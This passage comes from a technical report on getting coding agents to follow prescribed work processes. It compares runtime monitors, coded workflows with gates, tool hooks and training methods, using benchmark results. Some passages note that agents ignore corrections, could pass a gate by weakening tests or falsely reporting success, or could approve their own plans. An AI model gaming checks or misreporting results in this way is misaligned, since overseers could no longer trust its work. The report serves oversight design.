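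Agents most often failed to recover because they ignored the correction, which was the reason in 37 percent of the cases the researchers reviewed. An agent that has ignored the user's instruction may also ignore the monitor's.

### Detecting skipped phases with fixed rules

Wink relies on a model's judgement to find problems, while LivePlan, built by the group that ran the plan-compliance experiments, uses fixed rules. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan's rules for skipped phases, repeated actions and more than seven steps in the same phase. When a rule applies, a second model usually writes advice for the next step. If the agent is about to submit without validating its patch, for example, LivePlan also rejects that action, but allows it after five rejections in a row.

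The researchers compared LivePlan with two simpler versions on the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro. One used the same rules but sent only prewritten messages. The other had no rules and asked the advisor model to check the run every five steps.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | Previously resolved issues lost, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% | – |
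| Rules and prewritten messages | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% | 44 |
| Advisor every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% | 44 |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 11 |

LivePlan also improved plan compliance, mainly because agents completed more of the phases and did them in the right order. On SWE-bench Pro, the advisor cost 1 to 6 cents per issue.

Much of the gain in resolved issues probably came from the advisor's knowledge, not from better adherence to the process. The advisor was a stronger model than the agent and could comment on the bug itself. Prewritten messages, which can't be tailored to the bug, added only 2 to 6 percentage points. A team whose agent already uses the strongest available model can't add a stronger advisor.

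The last column is also hard to interpret, because an agent that runs again usually fails some issues it solved before. Two unmonitored runs of DeepSeek-V3 had different outcomes on 42 issues, so the model would normally lose several even with a harmless monitor. With LivePlan it lost only two, which is surprisingly few and worth confirming with repeated runs. LivePlan's gains were 3.4 to 9.9 points on issues with stable outcomes, compared with 5.5 to 15.2 on the full set.

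### How often to check

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they miss mistakes that leave no pattern in the agent's actions. When Wang and colleagues ran LivePlan on another benchmark, 35 of the 152 failed runs never triggered a rule. In these runs, the agent typically took reasonable steps but wrote a wrong or incomplete fix.

A model can catch some of these mistakes, but each check uses tokens. Wang and colleagues tested a monitor on 155 issues that an agent had failed to resolve alone. The agent resolved 23.9 percent of them when the monitor checked every 3 steps, and 14.2 percent when it checked every 15 steps. On the 145 issues that the agent had already resolved, frequent checks made little difference to the results but increased token use by half.

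Their own system, Cadence, therefore adjusts the interval between checks. It first checks after five steps, then waits two steps longer each time the run looks healthy, up to a maximum of 20. If it finds a serious problem, it discards the proposed action and returns to five-step intervals. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, Cadence raised the resolution rate from 17.0 to 42.3 percent and reduced total tokens from 1.42 to 1.03 million per task. With GPT-5 mini, a stronger agent, the rate rose only from 48.3 to 53.0 percent and token use increased by about 30 percent.

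These figures concern fixing bugs, not following a user's process. The best time to check a process rule is often obvious from the rule itself. If tests must run before a commit, the monitor should check when the agent tries to commit, however many steps the agent has taken by then.

### When a correction does harm

Small error rates add up over a run, as they do with long checklists. A monitor with a 3 percent chance of a false alarm per check will needlessly correct about a quarter of runs with ten checks. LivePlan's monitor intervened in 83 percent of MiniMax-M2.5's runs, although the model could resolve 52.5 percent of the issues alone. At least a third of the runs must therefore have been interrupted on issues the model could resolve without help.

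Many interruptions are harmless, but a wrong one can make a run fail. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent with the five-step advisor had just opened the file at the location of the bug. The advisor concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. Five steps later, the advisor suggested a patch, but the agent had already decided to finish and left the bug unfixed.

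A correction can also be accurate but unhelpful. In the repair of auth.ts described at the start, the agent skipped the reproduction test because the project already had three failing tests. A monitor checking the run against the four-phase plan would correctly report a missing phase and prompt the agent to write an unnecessary test. Liu and colleagues found that corrections sometimes confused agents that would otherwise have reached the right patch by a shortcut, possibly by remembering the fix.

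The correction can allow for such cases: "You have not written a reproduction test. Write one now, or name an existing test that fails because of this bug." The agent can then justify a sensible omission in one line, and a reviewer can check the named test.

*AgentTether* (2026) adds limits on when a monitor may intervene. Each correction needs direct evidence, such as a loop or an unexpected destructive action. The monitor then waits before intervening again and doesn't repeat reminders. These limits reduce excessive reminders, but a second violation during the waiting period may go uncorrected.

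Corrections can also take up the developer's time. Nanda and colleagues found that after a correction for specification drift, agents sometimes ended their turn to ask the user what to do. They consider the corrections justified but the extra turns undesirable. In a process with approval steps, though, the user may want the agent to ask.

### An order in which to try them

A team should first count how often the agent departs from the process in a sample of runs, so that it can tell whether a change helps. It can then try the following in order and stop once departures are rare enough:

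1. Rewrite the rule with a trigger, an action, evidence and a stopping point, and run the same tasks again.
2. Add a short reminder at the point where the agent usually departs. If it drops different phases in different runs, repeat the whole plan every few steps instead.
3. Split long jobs into sessions, with a file and a human check between them.
4. Run a monitor that records its warnings without sending them. Have developers mark each warning as right, wrong or right but unhelpful, and switch on corrections only for the kinds of departure where most warnings would have helped.

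Fixed rules are better for spotting missing or repeated steps, but a model is needed when recognizing a departure depends on meaning. If even one departure would be unacceptable, such as a production release without approval, the team should skip this list and have a program enforce the step.

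## Putting the order of work into code

A program can set the order of work and call the model only to carry out the current step. The model then can't skip a step, because it never chooses the next one. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small job that involves fetching eight web pages, summarising each one and writing a report. A model that runs the whole job may fetch one page twice, miss another or write the report too early. A three-line loop visits every page exactly once and needs the model only for the writing.

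Qi and colleagues argue that even a very good model can't guarantee that work happens in a set order, because it samples each decision about what to do next. The argument doesn't show how often a model will get the order wrong. Rare errors may be tolerable when applying a formatting rule, but probably not when releasing to production.

### A process with three gates

The pseudocode below plans a change, waits for approval, implements the plan and tests the result. Each comment gives the condition for moving to the next step.

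```
PLANNING:
repeat
    plan = ask_model("Read the code and write a plan", comments, tools: read)
    verdict, comments = ask_person(plan)
until verdict is "approved"          # Gate 1 opens: a person approved this plan

repeat at most 3 times
    reply = ask_model("Carry out this plan", plan, errors, tools: read, edit)
    if reply is "the plan does not work"
        undo the changes and go back to PLANNING with the reason
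    if any changed file is missing from the plan
        undo the changes and go back to PLANNING
                                     # Gate 2 opens: only planned files changed
    errors = run_tests()
    if there are no errors
        commit and stop              # Gate 3 opens: the program's test run passed
pass the work to a person
```

In the shop-discount example, the plan would list the pricing file and its test file. The model can't edit them during planning because that call gives it no tool for changing files. The program runs the tests itself, so the model can't pass the last gate by falsely reporting success. An agent could still pass by weakening a test, so the person who approves the plan should see which test files the agent may change. The program could also show those changes to a reviewer before the commit.

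Within each call, the model still decides which files to read, how to write the discount and in what order to edit the two files. If the tests must be written before the code, the program needs another gate between the two steps.

### Plans in the prompt and plans in code

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared plans that agents only read with plans that a program carried out. They tested three conditions:

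- No plan. The agent works in the usual loop, choosing one action at a time.
- Plan in the prompt. The model picks a planning mode and writes a plan, and the same loop then runs with the plan as part of its prompt.
- Planning-as-routing. The model picks a planning mode, and a program passes the task to a workflow written for that mode.

The four planning modes organise the work differently. In predefined mode, the agent commits to a full list of steps, such as finding the faulty function, reading it, fixing it and checking its callers. In sequential mode, it does one step at a time and may revise the rest after each result. Hierarchical mode divides the job into phases and the phases into single actions. In search mode, the model proposes several competing plans, the program runs each from a fresh copy of the project, and a model judge picks the best attempt.

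The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, all open models well below the current best. They worked on 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, 134 household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld, 204 web tasks from WebArena and 1,341 from Mind2Web. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds.

A rule-based verifier checks whether an agent followed the plan in its prompt. It removes any text that doesn't describe an action, then matches each remaining step to the agent's actions. It counts the plan's structure as preserved only if every step that can be scored has a match, in the planned order. Extra actions are allowed, so an agent whose plan was to take a mug from the countertop could look at two countertops and still pass.

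On SWE-bench Verified, the structure survived in 12.1 to 25.4 percent of runs, and usually less often in longer plans:

| Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

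The shares were 21.5 to 27.4 percent on ALFWorld, 28.2 to 44.6 percent on Mind2Web and 42.2 to 67.9 percent on WebArena.

### How strict the verifier is

These percentages probably make the agents look less compliant than they were, because one missing step fails the whole run. Qwen3.6-35B's plans on SWE-bench averaged 4.8 steps. If the model had a 74 percent chance of completing each step at the right point, about 24 percent of its runs would pass, which matches the observed figure.

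The same assumption explains most of the decline with length. A constant success rate of 74 percent per step predicts pass rates of about 26 percent for plans of four or five steps, 14 percent for six or seven and 7 percent for eight to ten. Qwen's actual rates were 22, 14 and 6 percent. The agent may have been equally unreliable at every step and failed longer plans more often because they had more steps, so the results don't show that it lost track of long plans.

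The verifier also counted some legitimate changes of plan as failures, because it compared each run with the plan the model had first declared. Nearly half of the SWE-bench plans from DeepSeek and Qwen used sequential mode, which lets the agent revise later steps. Some plans also included impossible steps. One plan printed in the paper includes running the full test suite, although the SWE-bench environment blocked test runs.

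People also found these runs hard to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 29 of 100 ALFWorld runs, with a kappa of 0.35. The verifier's agreement with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The paper reports no such check for SWE-bench, so the coding figures are evidence that agents often depart from their own plans, but they don't establish a precise rate.

The models also generated the plans, so the rate of compliance may differ when a developer writes the process and tells the agent to follow it.

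### What the coded workflows enforced

Oota and colleagues did not run the verifier on the coded workflows. They treat those runs as faithful by construction because the program's log shows that it issued the steps in order. But the model that carries out a step may not complete it. In three of the four modes, its prompt describes the step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and includes an instruction to ignore it if the task needs something else.

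The models did not complete most of the planned steps on SWE-bench. In hierarchical mode, DeepSeek planned 13.7 actions per issue and completed 2.0, and Qwen planned 9.4 and completed 2.4. Predefined plans allow a closer comparison because they were about as long in both conditions. When the plan was only in the prompt, 28 to 30 percent of the two models' predefined plans kept their structure. When a program issued the steps, only 1 percent of predefined plans were completed in full. The researchers measured these two figures differently and capped each run at 24 actions, so the comparison doesn't show that code made compliance worse. The results do show that Oota and colleagues enforced little more than the order in which the program offered the steps.

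### Better results with coded workflows

The coded workflows nevertheless solved more tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved on the two benchmarks with the clearest gains:

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Coded, mode chosen by the model | Coded, best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
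| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |

The paper's headline gains, from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, are DeepSeek's results with the best single mode. The researchers identified that mode by running all four on every task and comparing scores, so a team starting on new work wouldn't know which one to pick. When DeepSeek chose the mode itself, it resolved 41.5 percent of the SWE-bench issues, about 15 more out of 500 than with no plan, while Qwen and Gemma gained much more.

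Letting the model choose a mode worked less well than using the best single mode in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. (The paper reports this for all 12, but in its own results Gemma did better on WebArena when it chose, at 43.2 against 37.8 percent.) For ten of the combinations, the researchers also shuffled the choices randomly among the tasks, and success hardly changed. The models favoured certain modes but showed no sign of matching them to the task. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld by up to 15.6 percentage points, but the best gain on SWE-bench was 2.7 points.

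The cap of 24 actions doesn't equalise compute across the conditions either. Search mode ran more than three candidates per task on average, and hierarchical and search modes generally used more tokens and model calls than the others. To see how much of the results repeated attempts could explain, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times with no plan and had the same judge pick one attempt. On SWE-bench, this resolved 41.0 percent of issues with DeepSeek and 30.4 percent with Qwen, about the same as planning-as-routing. On ALFWorld, it reached 52.6 percent with DeepSeek and 66.4 percent with Qwen, well below search mode.

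For bug fixing, then, a team could have got a similar result by generating several patches and choosing the best one. The ALFWorld gains are too large for repeated attempts to explain, but they may not come from following a plan, because the prompts let the model ignore it. Each coded step also gives the model a fresh, short prompt that includes the original task, which may help in the same way as the reminders in the previous section.

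### Three ways to write the program

The workflows in that experiment were general-purpose, but other researchers have built systems in which the program encodes the process for a particular job. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has an expert write the procedure as source code. Qi and colleagues treat the model as a function that ordinary code calls. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that turns an existing written skill into a program.

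| Design | Who writes the sequence | What the model decides | Where the researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint First | An expert, sometimes starting from a model's draft | The content of a few fixed steps | Travel planning, incident diagnosis |
| LLM-as-Code | A programmer | The content of each step and, where the program asks, which branch to take | Operating a desktop computer |
| SIGIL | A model, from a written skill | Judgements within a step and anything the skill leaves open | Compliance procedures, general skill tasks |

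None of the three papers tests whether a coding agent follows a developer's process while it builds software, so their results apply to this topic only by analogy.

### Blueprint First: the same rules as text and as code

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba ran the most relevant comparison, in which agents planned trips under rules such as "visit each restaurant at most once". They put every rule from their program into the prompts of three other agents and tested all four systems on the same 100 trips with Claude Sonnet 4. Their system scored 37.2, and the best of the others, Google's multi-agent system ATLAS, scored 24.5. Their program removed each restaurant from the list of options once it was used, whereas the agents with the rules in their prompts could still break them.

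The direction of this result is plausible, but the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The score is supposed to be the average of two satisfaction rates, and the rates in the main results would give about 71 for the coded system and 64 for ATLAS. The paper also counts only 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 plans, although its main table shows that 46 percent of plans break at least one such rule.

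The headline comparison, a final pass rate of 35.56 percent against 18.00 percent for ATLAS, is also in doubt, because the researchers may have scored their system on different trips from its rivals. A rate of 35.56 percent matches 64 successes out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, but no whole number of successes in three runs of 1,000 tasks rounds to it.

Their production examples show the benefit of a gate more clearly. One workflow diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. Taking a memory dump briefly freezes the server, so the program blocks the dump until the server has stopped receiving user traffic. Before this check existed, about six dumps per quarter froze live servers, and none did afterwards. The workflow calls the model only twice per incident, to explain the cause and to suggest a fix.

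Another workflow assigns Android crashes to the responsible team. It drafts a ticket only after finding at least one suspect code change, and it passes the crash to a person if it can't locate the faulty source file. False tickets fell from about 30 to 8 percent. When the researchers removed the check for a suspect change, the workflow pointed to a file that didn't exist. The percentages are before-and-after figures from the company's own systems, without a control group, but it is easy to see how the checks could prevent false tickets.

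Writing such programs took fairly little work. The two diagnosis workflows have 332 and 290 lines of code. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with an agent, more than 90 percent passed a trial task within five rounds of dialogue. The rest either needed control flow that the system didn't yet support or had contradictory business rules, which someone would have had to resolve for a written process too.

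### LLM-as-Code: a strong score without a controlled comparison

In Qi and colleagues' design, a programmer specifies a function's inputs, outputs and purpose, and the model supplies the result when other code calls the function. The program can also prompt the model to pick the next stage and then branch on the answer. This leaves more room for judgement than a fixed list of steps, but the model can choose only among the branches the programmer wrote.

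The design also limits how much text the model has to read. Each call receives the history of the calls above it and short summaries of finished work, so its prompt grows with the depth of nested calls rather than the total number of steps. The model is then less likely to miss an instruction among old error messages.

The paper illustrates the kind of rules a model tends to drop with a skill for adding features to a Python project. The skill requires the agent to run the linter before any commit, run the tests before pushing, and update its branch before opening a pull request. Each rule is easy to write as an ordinary program statement.

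The evidence comes from outside coding. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, an agent built this way with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.8 percent in at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1 percent on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps, and the leaderboard's best system scored 80.4 percent. The results cover three groups of tasks. The researchers did not test their agent with the model controlling the loop, so its prompts and tools could account for some of the gain.

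### SIGIL: compiling a written skill

Many teams have already written their procedures as skills. The SIGIL compiler uses a model once to extract each requirement from a skill, label it mandatory, optional or forbidden, and arrange the operations in a graph. It then checks the graph for gaps and inconsistencies and translates it into a program by fixed rules. A release skill might read, "Run the tests, write the changelog, then tag the release. Never tag if a test fails." The compiled program would run the tests, stop if any failed, call the model to write the changelog and then create the tag.

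Dantanarayana and colleagues tried this on 11 public skills for work such as privacy compliance, audits and clinical reports. Four models carried out 33 tasks three times each. Working directly from the written skill, they met an average of 26.2 to 54.0 percent of the applicable requirements, including those about order. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four met 100 percent. With programs compiled by two other models, they met 96.4 to 100 percent.

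Automatically rewriting the instructions helped far less, raising GPT-4o's score on these skills from 32.6 to 37.2 percent after 45 trials. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might respond better to a rewrite. But Claude Opus 5 was also one of the four models that improved to 100 percent with compiled skills.

A perfect score still calls for some caution. On average, only 83.7 percent of the requirements became part of the program's structure, and the rest remained instructions to the model. To get a perfect score, Llama-3.1-8B must have followed all the remaining instructions in all 99 runs, although this small model met only 26.2 percent of requirements when it had the whole skill in its prompt. Shorter, more focused prompts may explain this, or the GPT-5 judge may have been too lenient because it was given the program as well as the record of the run. Experts reviewed the list of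 requirements, but the paper reports no human check of the judge's verdicts.

Compiled skills also improved results on SkillsBench, a set of 87 more general tasks. The average share of checks passed rose by 20.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 3.5 points for GLM-5.2. On the compliance skills, three of the models used 21 to 45 percent fewer tokens, not counting those used for compilation. Llama used more than twice as many because it no longer stopped halfway.

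The main new risk is a mistake in the compilation. A model may misread a written rule in one run and get it right in the next, but a mistake in the compiled sequence recurs in every run. Someone who knows the process should check the sequence before anyone relies on it.

### Checks around a single tool call

A team can enforce a single step with the hooks introduced at the start of this report, without writing a whole program. An existing agent still chooses its own actions, but a script runs checks at particular points in the loop. Anthropic and OpenAI both document hooks that run before a tool call, after it, and when the agent tries to end its turn.

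Hooks can reproduce much of the three-gate process. A hook before each edit could refuse the edit until a record of approval exists. The record has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or the agent could approve its own plan. A hook at the end of the turn could run the tests and, if any fail, send the agent back to work with the error message. A hook that runs after a tool call suits jobs like formatting a changed file. It doesn't suit prohibitions because it can't undo what the tool has already done, as Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Hooks*.

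Anthropic's *hooks guide* includes a script that protects certain files. It checks the path of any file the agent tries to edit against a list containing `.env`, `package-lock.json` and `.git/`. If the path contains one of these, the script exits with code 2, which blocks the edit, and sends the model the reason.

The script also shows how literal such checks are. It would block an edit to a harmless file called `config.environment.ts` because its name contains `.env`. If a team attached the script to the shell tool, it would let every command through, since a shell call contains a command and no file path.

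The actions that hooks cover vary between coding agents and versions. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation warned that Codex hooks that run before a tool call covered only shell commands, and not all of those. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (2026) describes how version 0.124 extended them to file patches and tools from outside servers. A team can test its gate by telling the agent to attempt the forbidden action with each of its tools.

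Codex also starts all matching hooks at the same time, so one hook can't stop another from running. Checks that depend on each other therefore belong in one script. Hooks are also a security concern because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, they run with the user's permissions in Claude Code. Codex requires the user to review and trust a hook before it runs, unless an administrator manages it.

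A hook that blocks actions is better at preventing a step than at making one happen. It can block a commit without tests, but it never runs if the agent doesn't try to commit. The hook at the end of the turn partly solves this because it runs whether or not the agent tries to commit. A process with many required steps is easier to enforce with a program that calls each step.

### Poor work inside a step

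A program can make the model review a change before the commit, but it can't ensure that the review is good. The SIGIL paper gives the example of a rule against sending health data to an outside company without a signed agreement. The program can enforce the check for the agreement, but if the model fails to recognise a record as health data, the program takes the wrong branch and sends it.

A model's usual behavior can also persist inside a coded step. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept revising its work within EvoDev's fixed workflow. A limit on the number of model calls or edits would have cut those revisions short, perhaps including some useful ones. Smaller steps leave less room for such behavior, but each additional step needs its own prompt, inputs and success condition.

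### Gates that open for the wrong reason

A gate tests a condition that a program can evaluate, and that condition is often only a proxy for what the team wants. A plan can have all the required headings and leave out the hardest part of the change, and a tired reviewer can approve it without reading it. A gate that waits for a failing test would open even if the test failed because of a misspelt module name, as in the test-first example. Qi and colleagues similarly point out that requiring an output format ensures the model's answer is well formed but not that it is correct.

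Gates are harder to pass as a formality when they rely on something the agent didn't produce. For example, the program could run tests that the agent can't edit. For an approval, it could show the reviewer the three riskiest files in the plan and ask for a decision on each. This takes more of the reviewer's time, so it makes sense only for changes where a careless approval would do serious harm.

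### Tasks that need another order

A fixed sequence also prevents sensible departures, such as skipping the reproduction test when repairing auth.ts. On ALFWorld, where the agent has to find out where things are, DeepSeek solved 55.6 percent of tasks with predefined plans and 63.3 percent with sequential plans, which it could revise.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar limit in simulated science experiments. Their coded procedure solved more tasks overall than an ordinary agent, but both failed on experiments in genetics and plant growth, which required discoveries that nobody could write into a procedure beforehand. They recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems. Qi and colleagues likewise accept that a model may be better at directing exploratory work.

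Most software projects include both exploratory work, such as finding the cause of an unfamiliar bug, and work that usually follows a known order, such as releasing the fix. A team can let the agent investigate freely with read-only tools and put gates around the edit, the tests and the release.

The program also needs a way to leave the sequence in cases its author didn't foresee. In the pseudocode above, the model can reply that the plan doesn't work and give a reason. The program then undoes the model's changes and returns the task to planning with that reason. The program should log each return. If the same reason keeps appearing, the sequence probably needs to change.

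## Where the habits come from and whether training can change them

Developers shape how a coding model works mainly through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded trajectories, often successful runs by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Either kind could produce habits that later override the process a user prescribes.

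The two studies that describe such habits in most detail suggest that they may come from training, but neither trained a model to find out. In the EvoDev study, Liu, Xu and colleagues hypothesise that Claude Sonnet 4 kept revising its code because it had overfitted to that pattern, meaning it had learned the pattern so thoroughly in training that it used it even where it didn't fit. In the plan-compliance study, Liu and colleagues also speculate that overfitting is a possible cause, along with the fine-tuning method, a crowded context window, leaked benchmark solutions and rewards for short-term success. These explanations lead to different predictions, some of which other experiments have tested.

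### Imitation of recorded trajectories

If habits come from imitation, a model fine-tuned on runs from one harness should do worse in others. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran open models in four harnesses before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved by two of the fine-tuned models, both trained on OpenHands runs, and by the models they started from:

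| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuned version (SWE-Lego) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned version (Nebius) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The gap between the best and worst harness widened after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning caused the divergence, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B resolved 72 percent fewer issues in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, while its fine-tuned version resolved 29 percent fewer. SWE-Lego performed far worse in OpenCode because the harness couldn't read its tool calls, not because of its working habits. The experiment also measured whether the models succeeded, not the order in which they did the work.

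Thangarajah and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs by another model, GLM-4.7, which had first written a plan and then carried it out. They tested the results in Claude Code, with and without a request to write a plan first:

| Training material | Resolved without a plan | Resolved with its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
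| Planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

They conclude that a model can learn to make plans without learning to use them. That is plausible, but the evidence is a gain of 15 issues out of 500 for one version and a loss of three for the other. It is clearer that much of the benefit of training did not carry over to other harnesses. Without a plan, training on both parts added 10 points in Claude Code, which supplied the training runs, but only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode.

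A small model can become even more dependent on a harness. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 52.92 at writing a missing method without a harness, while SWE-agent-LM-7B, a version trained for SWE-agent, scored 5.85. The 32B versions showed no such loss.

Some developers therefore train on several harnesses. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 1.3 billion tokens of runs from harnesses such as OpenHands and OpenCode, with their planning steps and reminders left in, and reports better generalisation in internal tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carried over well when only the harness changed, and attributes this to varied training environments. Varied training isn't always enough, however. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 also learned from several formats,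 but it resolved 50.8 percent of issues in Claude Code and only 15.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Success in many harnesses also doesn't prove that a model follows the process each one prescribes, since it could succeed by using the same routine in all of them.

### Rewards for the final result

A model rewarded only for a correct result gets the same reward whether or not it followed the user's steps. If this is why agents depart from prescribed steps, training with that reward should make them succeed more often without making them follow those steps more closely.

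In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), researchers trained models on about 40,000 math problems by imitation, by reinforcement learning on correct answers, or by both. The models became better at mathematics but not at following instructions. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on instructions with a gradually increasing number of constraints made models better at following instructions while keeping their reasoning ability. Neither experiment tested whether models follow a prescribed order of work in a long coding task.

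When models use tools, too, one model can get more answers right than another while following the procedure less closely. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gave seven models step-by-step procedures with artificial tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94 percent of the answers right but passed only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of steps. Qwen3-Next-80B got 43 percent of the answers right and passed 69 percent of those checks. Rewarding only correct answers would favour DeepSeek's way of working.

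### Remembered solutions

Exposure to benchmark solutions could either lower or raise compliance. On familiar issues, an agent that remembers the fix should skip more steps because it has little reason to reproduce the bug, while one that remembers the usual routine should follow it more closely. Liu and colleagues found lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro, which fits the remembered routine better, but those issues were also harder. A cleaner test would compare compliance on similarly difficult bugs reported before and after a model's training cutoff.

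Elkoussy and Perez found signs that models answered a simpler task from memory. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects, and gave them tools for listing and reading files. The two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but each of their correct answers contained at least one name or path that the tools had not returned. Correct answers fell from 52 percent on the most popular projects to 24 percent on the least popular, as one would expect if the models relied on memory. Popular projects may also differ in size and complexity, so popularity isn't a pure measure of how much the models saw of them in training.

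An explicit instruction to answer only from retrieved evidence hardly helped. The share of runs with a correct and fully supported answer rose from 0 to 0.3 percent for Qwen3.5-397B and from 0 to 3.4 percent for Gemma-4-31B.

### Instructions that fade

If early instructions lose influence as the context fills up, we would expect agents to follow the process at first and depart from it later. We would also expect more departures in longer runs, and reminders should prevent some of them.

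The bug-fixing experiment supports the fading explanation only weakly. Reminders clearly raised compliance for only one of the four models. The DeepSeek models had the shortest runs but departed from the prescribed order most, often at the very start, whereas Devstral-small had the longest runs and followed the order best. Fading can't explain a departure on the first step, though it may still matter in sessions that last for hours.

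### A reward for one good routine

Whatever caused a habit, a developer can try to train a better one. Mohsin and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Coder-30B. They first fine-tuned it on weighted examples of its own earlier runs, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

Reward = 3.0 × correctness + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit placement + 0.2 × process

Correctness is 1 if the patch passes the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. For verification, the researchers create faulty versions of the patch and measure what share the agent's own test detects. They add 0.5 if the test detects them all and subtract up to 0.5 if it wrongly accepts or rejects the agent's patch. The edit placement term rewards editing a plausible location that differs from those in other attempts. The process term rewards reproducing the bug before editing.

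Suppose a patch is correct, the test detects six of eight faulty versions, and the agent gets full marks for edit placement and process. The reward is 3.0 + 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 4.35. Without the reproduction step, the reward would be 4.15. An incorrect patch earns at most 2.1 and a correct one at least 2.5, so following the process can't make an incorrect patch score higher than a correct one. Training compares attempts at the same issue, so the 0.2 matters mainly when the attempts are otherwise about equally good.

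The researchers tested the model on 270 issues that they had kept out of training:

| Training | Resolved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for correctness only | 39.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then full reward | 43.0% |

The model trained with the full reward resolved about nine more issues than the model trained with the reward for correctness alone. Most of this gain seems to come from better tests. The median test had no assertions before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards, and the model's tests rejected 87.4 percent of incorrect patches, up from 73.0 percent. The gain was nearly the same on projects excluded from training, which suggests that the model hadn't simply memorised fixes.

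The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the process term, because no comparison removes only that term. It reports how often the agent reproduced the bug first for the fine-tuning stage, but not for the reinforcement learning that rewarded this step. After fine-tuning, the rate fell by about 2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and rose on four other benchmarks, for example by about 5 points on SWE-bench Pro.

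Mohsin and colleagues trained a model to follow one good routine, not whatever routine a user supplies. They rewarded it for reproducing the bug first, whether or not the prompt asked for that. To test whether it follows users' routines, they would have to tell the trained model to patch first, or to write no test, and see whether it did.

### Eight ways of working

Before training, Mohsin and colleagues tried eight working styles, including the strict test-first prompt, a neutral baseline, scenarios of visible behaviour, small increments and root-cause analysis. Together, the eight runs resolved 61 percent of the 500 issues, more than any single style did.

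Some of that comes from having eight attempts. Based on the paper's figures, eight attempts with the ordinary prompt covered about 48 percent of the same issues. The comparison is rough because the sampling differed, but the prompts seem to have changed how the model searched for a fix. The researchers didn't score whether each run followed its prescribed method.

After training, eight ordinary attempts covered 60.7 percent of the 270 held-out issues. The trained model therefore reached a similar range of solutions without being told to vary its method. This may be enough for a team that only wants bugs fixed, but it doesn't help a team that needs the agent to follow one particular method for its records.

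### Training on written skills

Skills differ from task to task, so training on them comes closer to teaching a model to follow what it is given. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, score each run from 0 to 1 on four aspects:

- Selection: the agent loads the right skills and no others.
- Following: it completes the key steps.
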